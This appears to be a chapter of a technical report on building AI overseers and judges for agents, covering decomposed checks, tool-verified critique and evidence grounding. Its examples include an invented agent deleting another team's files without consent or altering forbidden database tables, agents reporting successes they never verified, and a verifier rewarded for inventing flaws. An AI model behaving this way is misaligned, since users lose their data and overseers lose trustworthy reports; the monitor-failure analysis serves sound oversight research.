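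Changing the judge model or the format of the checks moved these results by only a few points. Going from two hand-written checks to six raised the share of flawed reports caught from 52% to 100%, while the share of correct reports accepted stayed at 96%. The hand-written checks had an advantage because their author knew which flaws to expect, but they still show that dividing an evaluation doesn't have to make it too strict. Without any checks, the main judge accepted every report that left out a planted finding, because its instructions didn't include looking for omissions.

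Extra questions did more harm on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers that people had compared with source documents. A judge that gave one overall verdict accepted 81% of the faithful answers and caught 88% of the unfaithful ones. With ten general checks, it caught 95% of the unfaithful answers but accepted only 41% of the faithful ones. One check rejected any conclusion beyond what the source directly stated, including about half of the faithful answers to questions that required combining several passages.

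### How small errors add up

If a run must pass every question, the overseer's errors compound. Suppose an overseer asks ten questions about a run that meets every condition, and answers each correctly 97% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that it accepts the run is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. At 95% accuracy, the chance is about 60%. A designer who tests each question separately might miss this problem.

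Treating the answers as independent is a simplification, because one misread screenshot can spoil several of them. But it worked well for the security reports, where multiplying the individual checks' pass rates predicted the share of correct reports accepted, with an error of at most 2 percentage points across 12 versions of the checks.

EleutherAI, a research group, saw a steeper decline when it had GPT-3 solve arithmetic problems step by step. Accuracy fell from 66% with one level of nesting to 39% with two and 17% with three. Compounding was only part of the cause, because GPT-3 also got a larger share of the individual steps wrong as the problems grew. Step-by-step answers were still far more accurate than direct ones, which were right 15%, 4% and 2% of the time. Splitting a problem can therefore help despite compounding if the model can barely do the whole task at once.

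The designer could let a run fail one question and still pass. Asgari and colleagues tried this with a set of model-written checks and accepted 69% of correct reports, up from 6%. But the one failed question may be the one that matters. In the invented example below, the overseer wrongly answers "no" to 3% of the conditions a run meets and misses 20% of those it breaks. The errors are independent, and each failed run breaks exactly one of ten conditions.

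| Combining rule | Successful runs rejected | Failed runs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer must be "yes" | 26% | 15% |
| One "no" is allowed | 3% | 80% |

For Heron, the lenient rule would approve the deletion whenever missing consent was the only problem the overseer found. It makes more sense to find the questions that cause false alarms and fix or remove them. Asgari and colleagues find them by splitting responsibility for each rejection equally among the failed checks. When an output must pass every check, each share equals that check's Shapley value, which is calculated with the averaging method from the substitution experiments. Adding up the shares over correct outputs shows which checks cause the false alarms. Counting the flawed outputs that failed only one check also helps, because removing that check would let them through.

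### What an isolated question loses

A claim can change meaning when it is taken out of context. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) gives the example of a false biography that calls Quentin Tarantino one of the most influential directors of 1930s cinema. One of the smaller claims from this sentence is "He was a director," which passes because it is true, even though the full sentence is badly wrong.

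Putting the context back causes a different problem. If the claim becomes "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director", a checker rejects it because of the date, even though the test was whether he directed films. Repeating the context in every claim can also count the same fact several times. For the same set of biographies, an average of 33% of claims were supported when the claims stood alone, and 46% when a model had added context. Wanner and colleagues suggest giving the checker the bare claim to check and the fuller version as background.

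Ought's judges had similar trouble with quotes. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and it was supported by quotes in which the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, but the clues were spread across the review, so no short quote could convey them. Similarly, an overseer of agents may not be able to interpret a message like "yes, go ahead" without the request it answered. The overseer therefore needs the whole exchange to answer questions about consent, but it needs only the commands to tell which folders the agent deleted.

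### Questions nobody thought to ask

A set of correct answers can still leave out the deciding fact. A model that bases its questions on the request to clear Heron's temporary files might ask whether the agent found both folders, emptied them and reported back. All three answers would be yes, but the mapping team would not appear in the record.

People find such gaps hard to see. Ought examined 9 false claims that its method had accepted and found that in 8 of them, the judges hadn't noticed that key evidence was missing. The rebuttals couldn't help much because they consisted only of quotes, and no quote can show that something is missing from a text.

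The Universal Verifier's search for side effects is one remedy, because it examines the whole run without relying on the original criteria. An open question can do a similar job because it covers cases nobody has thought of yet, though this can also make it look imprecise. In the security experiment, the researchers showed a model reports marked pass or fail according to the flaws they had planted, and it learned to check whether a report mentioned every other real weakness in the inventory. With that check, the judge caught every report that left out a weakness the other checks hadn't anticipated. When a model later reviewed the list of checks without the pass/fail labels, it deleted this one as vague, and the judge then caught only between 8% and 25% of those reports.

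Looking at the system before writing the questions can also help. *VeriCUA* explores the application or the recorded run before writing its requirements. It can learn, for example, where a note-taking app stores its files, then check there whether a note was saved. However, a model that has seen what the agent did may write requirements to match, which is why Rosset and colleagues hid the run from the model writing the criteria. *VeriCUA* guards against this by requiring the user's instruction to justify every mandatory requirement, so exploration can show where to look for evidence but can't add a condition for success.

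### Combining the answers

Adding or averaging scores lets a good result on one question make up for a bad one on another. If the Heron agent gets 1 for clearing the files, 1 for running valid commands and 0 for consent, its average is 0.67, which might be enough to pass.

Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, give the example of an argument that Qatar hosted the 2022 World Cup, that the capital of Qatar is Dubai, and that the answer is therefore Dubai. The logic is valid, but the second step is false. They scored reasoning steps on seven qualities, including logic and factual support, and combined the scores into one number for training a model. Steps with poor logic or support couldn't earn a high number, and the rest received a weighted average of their scores. The model did no better than one trained without the seven scores, and dropping any one score changed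 the result by at most one question in 100.

They then tried a method they call evidence-locked selection, which uses evidence to limit what a judge can overrule. For questions about a set of documents, the system starts with several candidate answers and keeps the most common one by default. The judge's choice replaces it only if the documents contain that choice word for word and don't contain the most common answer. If the documents contain neither, the system can use a separately derived answer if they contain it.

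On 300 questions, this rule was right 17.3% of the time, compared with 15.7% when the judge chose freely and 15.3% for the most common answer. In a second test on 30 questions, the locked rule scored 26.7%, the free judge 10% and the most common answer 20%. The rule replaced the most common answer eight times and never replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The samples and models were small, and the rule's gain over the most common answer in the second test came from two questions.

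The experiments don't isolate the effect of adding up the scores. Zhang and colleagues tested the combined score as a training reward and the locked rule as a way to choose between finished answers. The locked rule also depends on matching text and a new candidate answer, not on the seven scores. So the evidence for limiting a judge's power to overrule is better than the evidence that summing ruined otherwise useful scores.

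Averaging can help in other cases. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) scores coding agents' work on whether it meets the task's requirements, whether its output has the right format and whether the logs are free of errors. Each score alone was 75.2% to 76.4% accurate, and their average was 78.3% accurate. All three are imperfect signs of whether the work is correct, so averaging can cancel out some of the noise. In the Heron case, however, consent is a condition that the deletion has to meet, and tidy logs are no evidence that the mapping team agreed.

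*VeriCUA* divides requirements into hard ones, which a run must meet, and soft ones, which can't make up for an unmet hard one. It marks each requirement as met, unmet or unknown. A run succeeds if every hard requirement is met and fails if any hard requirement is unmet. *VeriCUA* marks a requirement unmet only when separate checks each find that it wasn't met, which limits how false alarms add up across requirements. If two independent checks each raised a false alarm 3% of the time, both would do so together only 0.09% of the time, and a successful run with ten such requirements would avoid being wrongly failed about 99% of the time.

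If no hard requirement is known to be unmet, but it is still unclear whether one was met, *VeriCUA* can decline to give a verdict. On AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, it gave a verdict on 82% of runs and was right on 95.1% of those. An ordinary judge using the same model gave a verdict on every run and was right on 78.4%. If each abstention is counted as a rejection, *VeriCUA* was right on 90.5% of all runs, so its advantage didn't come only from skipping difficult cases.

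## Checking an overseer's claims with tools

When an overseer lacks the evidence to answer a question, it can abstain, as *VeriCUA* does, or it can use a tool to look for the answer. Tool-verified critique is a procedure for doing this with the overseer's own claims. For Heron, it could go like this:

1. The overseer states a claim that a tool can check, such as "Only Heron used /shared/heron-cache." A claim like "The clean-up looks safe" is too vague.
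2. It chooses a tool whose result could prove the claim wrong. A file listing would show who owns the files. If the agent has already deleted the folder, the overseer needs a listing from a backup.
3. It reads the result, which shows that the mapping team owned most of the files.
4. It revises its critique by withdrawing the claim, and then checks whether anyone asked the mapping team.

Each kind of tool suits different claims and leaves something open:

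| Tool | A claim it can check | What its result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Code execution | "The function accepts an empty file" | Inputs that nobody tried |
| Web search | "This library sorts in ascending order" | Whether the page is right and up to date |
| Calculator | "The three invoices total 4,150 euros" | Whether those are the right invoices |
| Query of the environment | "The mapping team owns these files" | What was true before the query |

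You and colleagues describe the process in general terms. At step *t*, the overseer has a state *s*ₜ, which holds everything it has found so far. It carries out a check *a*ₜ, gets a result *o*ₜ, and updates its state:

*s*ₜ₊₁ = u(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

After the last step, *T*, the overseer derives its verdict, *ŷ* = g(*s*_T), from what it has found. The checks can follow a fixed list, or the overseer can choose each one based on earlier results. Scoring the same material several times and taking a vote doesn't count, because it adds no evidence and no check builds on another.

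### Correcting answers with a search engine

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao et al., 2023) introduced this loop for models that correct their own answers. The model writes an answer, tests it with a tool, writes a critique based on the result, and revises the answer if the critique finds a fault. For factual questions, the tool was a Google search that returned up to 400 characters from the top page. For arithmetic problems, the model wrote a short program, and a Python interpreter returned its result or error message. For continuing a text without writing anything toxic, the tool was Perspective API, which scores text for insults and similar content.

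Gou and colleagues also ran the loop without tools, so that the model had to rely on its own opinion of its answer. The results for ChatGPT were:

| Task | First answer | Revised without a tool | Revised with a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, average F1 (overlap with the correct answer) | 62.1 | 64.4 | 69.8 |
| Arithmetic problems solved | 72.5% | 77.0% | 78.2% |
| Prompts that led to a toxic text | 19.2% | 22.3% | 4.0% |

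Search clearly helped with facts, but ChatGPT achieved most of its arithmetic gain even without the interpreter. The accuracy of an older model, text-davinci-003, rose by 2.1 points with the interpreter and fell by 1.8 points without it. The toxicity result is less impressive than it looks, because Perspective API both guided the model's revisions and measured the outcome.

The loop also seems to have made some correct answers wrong. When Gou and colleagues let ChatGPT revise only the arithmetic answers that were wrong, it solved 83.9% of the problems instead of 78.2%. An overseer doesn't know in advance which answers are wrong, so it needs tools that confirm correct work as reliably as they detect errors.

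### Choosing a tool for someone else's answer

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) gave similar tools to judges that choose the better of two responses. For each tool, a model first answers questions about each response, such as whether running code might help assess it. If no tool seems useful for either response, an ordinary judge decides. If tools seem useful for only one, the system picks at random between the ordinary judge and the tools.

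The fact-checking tool splits an answer into single facts and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone. For example, one answer about the Leaning Tower of Pisa said that "the final design included nine stories", and the rewritten fact must name the tower for a search to be useful. A model then runs up to three searches per fact and decides whether the results support it. The code tool runs the program and can write its own tests, but passes only its conclusion to the judge. The third tool uses the same code interpreter to check calculations. Finally, the judge model reads the question, both answers and all the tool results, and picks an answer.

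Findeis and colleagues compared several judges with and without these tools. The strongest ordinary judge overall was GPT-4o with a detailed prompt called ArenaHard, which asks the judge to write its own answer first. The table shows how often it chose the right answer:

| Material | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 78% | 80% |
| Hard programming problems | 38% | 72% |
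| Mathematics problems from RewardMATH | 87.9% | 92.6% |
| Arithmetic problems that GPT-4o had failed | Higher than with tools | About 56% |

A simple prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy on long factual answers from 63% to 81%, so most of the gain seen with searches was available without them. Non-expert human annotators chose the right answer about 77% of the time when they didn't call a tie.

The large gain on hard programming problems is partly due to how the researchers built the test. The correct programs came from an existing dataset, and GPT-4 wrote the incorrect ones. The ordinary judges did worse than guessing, perhaps because they preferred code that resembled their own. Running the programs gave the judge evidence that didn't depend on style.

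Tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 points on simple programming tasks, where GPT-4-class judges were already right more than 97% of the time. Findeis and colleagues suspect that running the code added noise. Giving GPT-4o a search engine and a code interpreter, without the steps for choosing and using them, did not notably improve its judgments on any of the four datasets they tried.

### Searching while judging code, and inspecting the result

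*Beyond Output Correctness* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,069 wrong verdicts from three existing judges of the reasoning that models write while working on code. The researchers used GPT-5.2 to assign causes and checked a sample by hand. When a judge had failed to check a claim that needed outside evidence, 85% of the errors were missed failures. One judge compared the reasoning with its own reference answer, and 97% of the errors from this practice were missed failures. A judge that misunderstands a library will repeat the mistake in its reference answer.

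Their own judge, VERA, can search the web when the reasoning makes a technical claim, for example about what a library function does. Li and colleagues tested it with and without search, using the small model GPT-4o-mini. They scored it by AUROC, here the chance that sound reasoning gets a higher score than flawed reasoning:

| Coding task | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Writing functions | 0.65 | 0.69 |
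| Fixing problems in real software | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Summarizing code | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Finding bugs | 0.67 | 0.72 |

Search helped on every task. It helped most on real software, where the judge did no better than guessing without it. That result is uncertain, because only 21 of the 111 pieces of reasoning were sound. Even with search, the scores are too low for VERA to approve work alone.

A search engine can't show what an agent left behind on a computer. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested judges that can gather evidence themselves. The benchmark has 155 tasks and 516 recorded attempts, covering web research, files and databases, and office programs. For all tasks except web research, they replayed the agent's actions to recreate the final state, and the judge could then open files, query tables or look at the screen.

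Tools raised the average F1 score from 59 to 72 for GPT-5-mini and from 64 to 77 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The best judge without tools, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75, so a weaker model with tools can roughly match a stronger one without them. But on file tasks, tools lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 70 to 63.

F1 in *AJ-Bench* combines the share of successes that a judge accepts with the share of its acceptances that are right. It can therefore rise while the judge misses just as many failures, as DeepSeek's results show:

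| Task | Missed failures, without and with tools | False alarms, without and with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 50% → 49% | 30% → 9% |
| Research that takes several linked steps | 21% → 36% | 49% → 17% |
| Spreadsheets | 33% → 19% | 28% → 21% |

On file tasks, the judge still accepted half of the failed attempts. In multi-step research, it accepted more wrong items than before. Finding some supporting evidence may make a judge more likely to accept the rest, though Shi and colleagues didn't test this explanation. A higher F1 score like this would offer little reassurance about an overseer whose main job is to stop harmful actions.

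### Facts that don't decide the case

Tools can supply missing evidence and correct misreadings, but they can't determine what is acceptable. In one *AJ-Bench* task, a user told an agent to find all files with duplicate content and move them to a new folder. The judge compared the files' contents, correctly found seven pairs, and saw that the agent had left one file from each pair in its original place. It then considered whether the user wanted to move every copy or only the extras, and called the agent's choice "defensible". The benchmark required every copy to move. Checking the files again wouldn't have changed the verdict, because the judge had the facts right but interpreted the instruction differently from the benchmark.

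VERA handles such ambiguity with a second model call, which rates how ambiguous the task is, *a*, and how well the reasoning handles the ambiguity, *h*, both from 0 to 1. If *a* is at least 0.4 and *h* is below 0.5, the score falls by *a*(1 − 2*h*), though never below zero. With *a* = 0.8 and *h* = 0.25, for example, the penalty is 0.4. This step penalizes overconfident reasoning but can't determine what the user meant. It added at most 0.03 to AUROC, much less than search did on most tasks.

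### How a check goes wrong

Shi and colleagues sorted the errors of judges with tools into four types. For DeepSeek without extended reasoning, the shares across seven groups of tasks were:

| Type of error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The judge didn't run a check it needed | 0–22% |
| It chose the wrong tool | 0–3% |
| It misread the result | 40–67% |
| It had the right evidence but reasoned wrongly from it | 11–54% |

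Misreading was the most common type of error in six of the seven groups. The shares are rough because some groups contained few attempts and the published examples fit their labels loosely. In the example labeled as a missing check, the judge had searched for the required file, found that it didn't exist and concluded that the agent had failed. The recorded verdict was still a pass, possibly because of a fault in the software that extracted it.

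When the overseer decides whether to run a check, it may skip the ones it needs most. If it is sure that /shared/heron-cache belongs to Heron, it has no reason to look up the owner. A designer can make some checks compulsory, such as an ownership lookup before any verdict on a deletion, so that they don't depend on the overseer having doubts.

An overseer can also check the wrong thing. One *AJ-Bench* task was to fix a bug in an object-recognition program, where one layer expected the wrong number of inputs. The agent changed an unrelated line. The judge read the whole file and analysed the agent's change at length, but never checked the layer's dimensions. Shi and colleagues call this a misread result, but the judge's mistake was to examine the change instead of whether the bug was fixed. A better check would have started from the bug, for instance by running the program with an input that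 made it fail.

Findeis and colleagues found a similar problem when they reviewed 30 wrong verdicts on general tasks. In 9 cases, the judge had used an unsuitable tool. For example, it sometimes fact-checked two answers to a dangerous request and preferred the more accurate one, when the right response was to refuse. In 18 cases, including 6 of those 9, the ordinary judge without tools was wrong too.

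The overseer still has to interpret the result of a well-chosen check. A search may return an outdated page, or a test may fail because the testing software is missing a file. The overseer needs to see enough of the raw result to notice such problems. If a tool returns only "failed", the overseer can't tell whether the program or the test is faulty.

### When a correct answer hides a bad argument

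Even a check that works perfectly can mislead an overseer that treats it as approval of what it didn't cover. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examined a closely related case, in which overseers of physics solutions receive a trusted final answer. Three models wrote 237 solutions, in numbered steps, to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult problems. Physicists and language models looked for the first false step in each solution, and the lead author settled disagreements. They found that 130 solutions were sound, 83 had a wrong final answer, and 24 had the right answer but contained a false step.

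Eight models then looked for errors, first without the correct answer and then with it. Their instructions warned that a correct answer doesn't prove that the reasoning is sound. With the answer, their average balanced accuracy rose from 0.64 to 0.80. The share of wrong-answer solutions they flagged rose by 30 percentage points, but the share of the 24 solutions with hidden errors they flagged fell by 8 points. Because there were only 24, the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a 20-point drop to a 3-point gain. The study therefore doesn't establish that the trusted answer either helped or hurt the models' detection of hidden errors.

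The higher overall score is a poor measure of how well the overseers checked the reasoning, because a program that only compared final answers would have reached a balanced accuracy of 0.89 on these solutions without catching any hidden errors. The overseers named the exact first false step in 38% of the flawed solutions when they had the answer, up from 26% without it. Only two of the 24 hidden errors undermined the argument for the answer. The rest were errors in side remarks, slips that the model later repaired, or mistakes that didn't affect the result.

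A second experiment gives stronger evidence because it changed only the answer presented as correct. Yeadon and colleagues took 82 solutions with wrong conclusions and told seven of the overseers that each wrong conclusion was the known correct answer. The share of these solutions that the overseers flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no answer. In 177 cases, an overseer working without an answer had correctly identified the faulty step. When given the false answer, the same overseer passed the solution in 55% of those cases, compared with 1% when given the true answer.

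More capable overseers were no harder to mislead. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of these flawed solutions when given no answer, but only 19% when given the false one. False answers also led overseers to flag sound solutions, at a rate 58 percentage points higher than with the true answer across 50 solutions. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the overseers blamed a step within the reasoning, although the reference standard listed no error there.

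Trusted answers are often wrong. Of the 99 questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, 16 had an incorrect or physically flawed reference answer. They corrected the errors before the first experiment, but many evaluation teams would not have noticed them.

Committing to a verdict before seeing the answer may help the overseer. When the overseers did this and could then revise their verdicts, they named the exact faulty step in 42% of the flawed solutions. They also withdrew some correct objections once they saw that the final answer was right. An overseer of agents could likewise read the log and write down its concerns before it sees any test results, and then drop a concern only if a test is relevant to it.

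### A test suite that passes

In an invented example, a user asks an agent to correct the totals in Heron's monthly reports. The user adds, "Don't change the database tables, because the finance team reads them directly." The agent adds a column called "rounded_total" to one table and rewrites the code to use it. The overseer claims that the totals are now correct and runs the project's 140 tests. All the tests pass, and the overseer approves the work.

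The tests are good evidence for the overseer's claim, but none of them covers the user's instruction. To check whether the agent followed it, the overseer needs a second claim, "The tables have the same columns as before", and a check that compares the table definitions before and after the agent's work. This check finds the new column, so the overseer should reject the change even though the totals are correct.

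Now suppose the agent had added an index, which speeds up searches but leaves every column unchanged. The same comparison would reveal the index. But whether an index counts as a change to the tables depends on what the user meant, so the overseer would have to interpret the instruction or ask.

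## Requiring evidence for every finding

A designer can require an overseer to cite evidence already in the log for each finding, then check whether the log supports the finding. This helps because overseers sometimes invent findings. *CAPE* (2025), which describes a way to train models on explicit policies, reports that verifiers invented problems 19% of the time, and that the rate fell to 4% when a second model checked whether each reported problem existed.

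### Four checks on one finding

In another version of the Heron case, the agent's log contains these lines (`mv` moves files and `rm -r` deletes a folder):

| Line | Log entry |
|---|---|
| 211 | `ls -l /shared/heron-cache` shows north.tiles and south.tiles (owner: mapping) and old.tmp (owner: heron) |
| 212 | `mv /shared/heron-cache/*.tiles /mapping/tiles` |
| 213 | `rm -r /heron/tmp` |
| 214 | `rm -r /shared/heron-cache` |

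The overseer reports, "The agent deleted the mapping team's tiles." There are four grounding checks it might have to pass, from weakest to strongest:

| Check | Evidence that fails it |
|---|---|
| A citation is present | The overseer names no line. |
| The quotation occurs in the log | It quotes line 214 as `rm -r /mapping/tiles`, but the line contains a different command. |
| The quotation supports the claim | It quotes line 213 correctly, but that folder held no tiles. |
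| Nothing elsewhere in the log overturns the claim | It quotes the owner from line 211 and the deletion from line 214. Together they support the claim, but line 212 moved the tiles out first. |

The finding is false, and only the last check is certain to reveal that. The overseer might still be right to reject the run, because the agent moved another team's files without asking, but it would need a different finding to justify the rejection.

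A program can do the first two checks by matching text, as long as every log entry has a fixed label. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026), a study of how investigators reconstruct what agents did, points out that a label such as "in-3" is useful only if the investigator can tie it to a particular record. A correct guess about which record the label refers to doesn't count as evidence.

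A model or a person has to do the third check, and they also have to notice who wrote the quoted text. The words "removed only Heron's temporary files" might appear in the log because the agent wrote them in its summary, in which case they are poor evidence of what it deleted.

The fourth check takes the most work because the reader has to search the rest of the log. Leaving this search to the overseer is also risky. In one of Xu's experiments, four judges listed the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict. When their verdicts were wrong, two of the judges had usually listed the counterevidence they then overrode. The other two had done so in 27 of 58 and 13 of 37 wrong verdicts. A designer could have a separate model look for counterevidence, and hold back any finding until the overseer has responded to what that model found.

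*Veritas* (2026) uses a similar sequence to audit the programs that score agents on benchmarks. A language model reads a program's code and reports suspected defects. The file and line it cites must exist and contain the code it describes. The finding must then survive an attempt to refute it, and any doubt counts as refutation. Where possible, the researchers also run a test case that should trigger the defect, which goes beyond grounding because it produces new evidence. As a control, they gave the model one program written to be correct and one with a planted defect. The model reported nothing on the first and found the defect in the second, but two programs are too few to estimate an error rate.

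### Citations and entailment models

Kumar and colleagues, who compared judges with and without source material, also tried numbering the source's sentences and requiring the judge to cite them for every complaint. False complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, while the share of real errors the judge found fell by only half a percentage point.

Requiring evidence for every finding takes little effort to try, but the evidence that it helps is limited. The researchers ran the experiment once, on 166 answers, of which only 33 were error-free. They had predicted that false complaints would drop by at least 25%, but the drop was 14%. The judge still made nearly three false complaints about each correct answer, so a citation alone is weak evidence that a complaint is true.

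For the third check, whether a quotation supports a claim, they tried a small entailment model, which only judges whether one text follows from another. When they used it to compare claims directly with the source, it found 64% of the errors. But it also gave high support scores to claims that contained an error, with a median of 0.986, compared with 0.995 for claims that didn't.

The same model did much better when the researchers combined many of its comparisons into a graph. The graph links each claim in an answer to the sentences that support or contradict it, and certain patterns of links count as errors. Each reported error comes with the sentences and probabilities behind it, so a person can trace it. The researchers compared this method with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 390 answers that had been written from source material:

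| | Entailment graph | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors found | 0.927 | 0.915 |
| False complaints per error-free answer | 5.6 | 7.5 |

A small language model decided which complaints matched real errors, so the exact figures are less certain than they look. The method also did barely better than guessing on summaries, with a balanced accuracy of 0.522 compared with 0.5 for guessing. It flagged 96% of the summaries with invented content, but also 92% of the correct ones. Summaries paraphrase their sources, and the entailment model treated paraphrase as a lack of support.

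An overseer's findings are often paraphrases too. "The agent deleted the shared folder" restates a command in plain English, and a small entailment model might not match the sentence to the command. Before relying on such a model, a designer should run it on correct findings in the overseer's usual wording and see how many it rejects.

### Good answers without evidence

An overseer also has to check the agent's own claims, because an agent can give a good answer without having seen anything to support it. *EVIDENT* tests this with 220 tasks on real English and Korean websites. For each task, people wrote down in advance what an agent would have to see to justify its answer. The benchmark then sorts each run into one of four categories, shown here with the results for Gemini CUA, the strongest of the six agents tested:

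| Category | Did the answer complete the task? | Did the agent see the required evidence? | Did the evidence support its main claims? | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True success | Yes | Yes | Yes | 48.6% |
| Claim-ungrounded success | Yes | Yes | No | 21.8% |
| Hallucinated success | Yes | No | Yes or no | 12.7% |
| Task failure | No | Yes or no | Yes or no | 16.8% |

An overseer that looked only at the answers would have counted about 83% of these runs as successes.

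In one task, a user with a finance background and no technical experience wanted a beginner-friendly data analytics certificate from Coursera. The agent waited on the home page without opening anything, then recommended Google's certificate, describing its curriculum and giving reasons it would suit someone from finance. The home page showed that the certificate existed and who offered it, but not whether it suited beginners. The recommendation may well be good, but the agent hadn't checked that requirement, which mattered most to the user.

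The AI judge made a similar mistake when it evaluated this run. The requirement called for a course description or curriculum, but the judge accepted the course title as proof of what the course covers, and the researchers had to correct it. A model that does grounding checks can therefore fail the third check itself.

*EVIDENT*'s judge turns each screenshot into text, matches the agent's claims and the required evidence to that text, and decides whether the text supports them. On 126 runs, three judge models chose the same category as people 90.5% of the time on average. Turning screenshots into text first seems to improve agreement a lot. One judge agreed with people on 89% to 97% of runs, depending on their length, when it worked from the text, but on only 58% to 72% when it worked from the screenshots.

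Three people also reviewed all 27 Gemini runs that the main judge had labelled hallucinated successes, and all three confirmed the label on 25. Most of these labels were therefore right, but this review can't show how many hallucinated successes the judge missed.

The text can also omit evidence. In the earlier example of missing photograph details, the agent had said that a table in a furniture listing had a round top and slim legs. The photograph showed both, but the extraction step recorded neither, so none of the three judges recognised the run as a true success. To reduce such errors, a designer could have the system check any claim about an image that the text doesn't support against the original screenshot before the overseer rejects it.

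How much evidence is enough can be a matter of judgment. In another run, an agent used a website's search box and correctly reported that Oklahoma City had no active storm warning. A human annotator and one judge accepted the search results as evidence. The other two judges failed the run because the agent hadn't opened the city's alerts page. Everyone had the same facts about what the agent did, so the designer would have to settle the disagreement by stating what counts as sufficient evidence.

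### Scores that the log doesn't support

Overseers invent successes as well as faults. In *OmniStepBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 42 models on 233 tasks and used a language model to help score 4,096 of the runs. They then used simple rules, such as checking whether the agent had called a tool or written a file, to flag 182 positive scores for runs that showed little sign of work. A second judge from a different model family read the log, the final files, the rubric and the first judge's reasons. It found no evidence for 143 of the flagged scores, and the researchers set those to zero.

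The unsupported scores fell into five patterns:

| Pattern | What happened | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock loop | The agent repeated much the same steps until it ran out of space, but still got credit | 86 |
| Rubric leakage | The judge mistook the reference answer in the rubric for the agent's answer | 26 |
| Pseudo-tool-call credulity | The agent wrote text that looked like a tool call but ran nothing | 20 |
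| Output instability | The output was incomplete or malformed | 7 |
| Timeout with credit | The agent ran out of time, but still got credit | 4 |

In a case of rubric leakage, a user asked which places in a table had unusual areas or populations. The agent answered that there were none, but the judge wrote that the agent had correctly identified two, and named the two from the reference answer. Requiring every quotation to come from the agent's output would have caught this error, because the agent never mentioned either place.

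Matching quotations wouldn't have been enough in another case. An agent had to name the disease that killed a book's author and save the answer in a file called answer.txt. It wrote the right answer inside text that resembled a command to write a file, but it never ran the command. The judge still gave full credit. The quotation was real but didn't support the claim that the agent had created the file. Checking whether answer.txt existed would have revealed the judge's error.

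On 100 runs, the audit reduced the average difference from human experts' scores from 0.098 to 0.049 on a scale from 0 to 1. But 124 of the 143 unsupported scores came from models that the researchers ran on a single graphics card with limited room for long logs, and the deadlock loops and imitation tool calls occurred only in those models' runs. The same patterns may be much rarer with stronger agents. The audit did not examine positive scores that the rules hadn't flagged, or low scores that should have been higher.

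### Whether a flaw exists and whether the score follows

A finding can be false, or it can be true and still not justify the verdict. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems in a system that checks mathematical proofs. Its verifier lists a proof's flaws and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed.

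At first, they trained the verifier with a reward that depended on the format of its response and on how close its score *s*′ came to an expert's score *s*:

R = R_format × R_score, where R_score = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

This reward had a loophole. If a proof deserved 0, the verifier could earn full reward by giving it 0 and inventing a flaw to explain the score, because the reward didn't depend on whether the flaw was real.

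To close the loophole, they trained a second model to review the verifier's analysis, which they call meta-verification. They trained it on analyses that human experts had graded. It checks whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the score under the rubric. For example, the verifier might give a proof 0 because step 4 divides by zero, when step 4 contains no division. Or it might give a proof 0 for leaving out one routine detail, which may be a real flaw, but the rubric calls for 0.5.

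The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the quality score from this review:

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

Because the terms are multiplied, the verifier gets no reward for an analysis with a quality score of 0, even if its score for the proof is exactly right. The average quality of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores for proofs stayed as accurate. The same model supplied the reward and measured the improvement in quality, so part of the gain could come from the verifier learning what that model scores highly rather than from better analyses.

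Inventing a flaw is a failure of perception, while giving a score that doesn't follow from real flaws is a failure of judgment. A single score for the review's quality mixes the two, so a designer who wants to know which stage to repair should record separately whether the flaws are real and whether the score follows from them.

### What the overseer left out

Grounding checks are much better at catching invented findings than missing ones. They only remove unsupported findings from an overseer's report, so any real fault the overseer missed stays missing. The procedure in *CAPE* has this limit because it goes through the reported problems one by one and keeps those that pass. If an overseer overlooks the mapping team and reports no problems, there is nothing to check.

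A strict citation rule can make an overseer omit true findings that have no line to quote, such as "Nobody asked the mapping team." *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) offers a way around this by requiring each criticism of an answer to come with a "witness", meaning enough evidence for a verifier to evaluate the criticism. The witness can be a counterexample or point to a specific gap, such as a major claim with no justification. For Heron, the witness could be a search of every message the agent sent, showing that none went to the mapping team.

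That search is only convincing if the log contains all the messages. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested what judges do when a record has gaps. The judges had to decide whether a cited document was still in force, using the documents' texts and a publisher's record of replacements. When the researchers removed some entries from the record, the judges caught far fewer outdated citations than they had from the texts alone, and they usually didn't mention the gap. When the researchers marked the record as incomplete or unverified, three of the four judges again caught most of the outdated citations they had started missing, but their false alarms also returned. A record for an overseer should therefore include a note on what it covers, for example "messages sent through the company chat, but not email".

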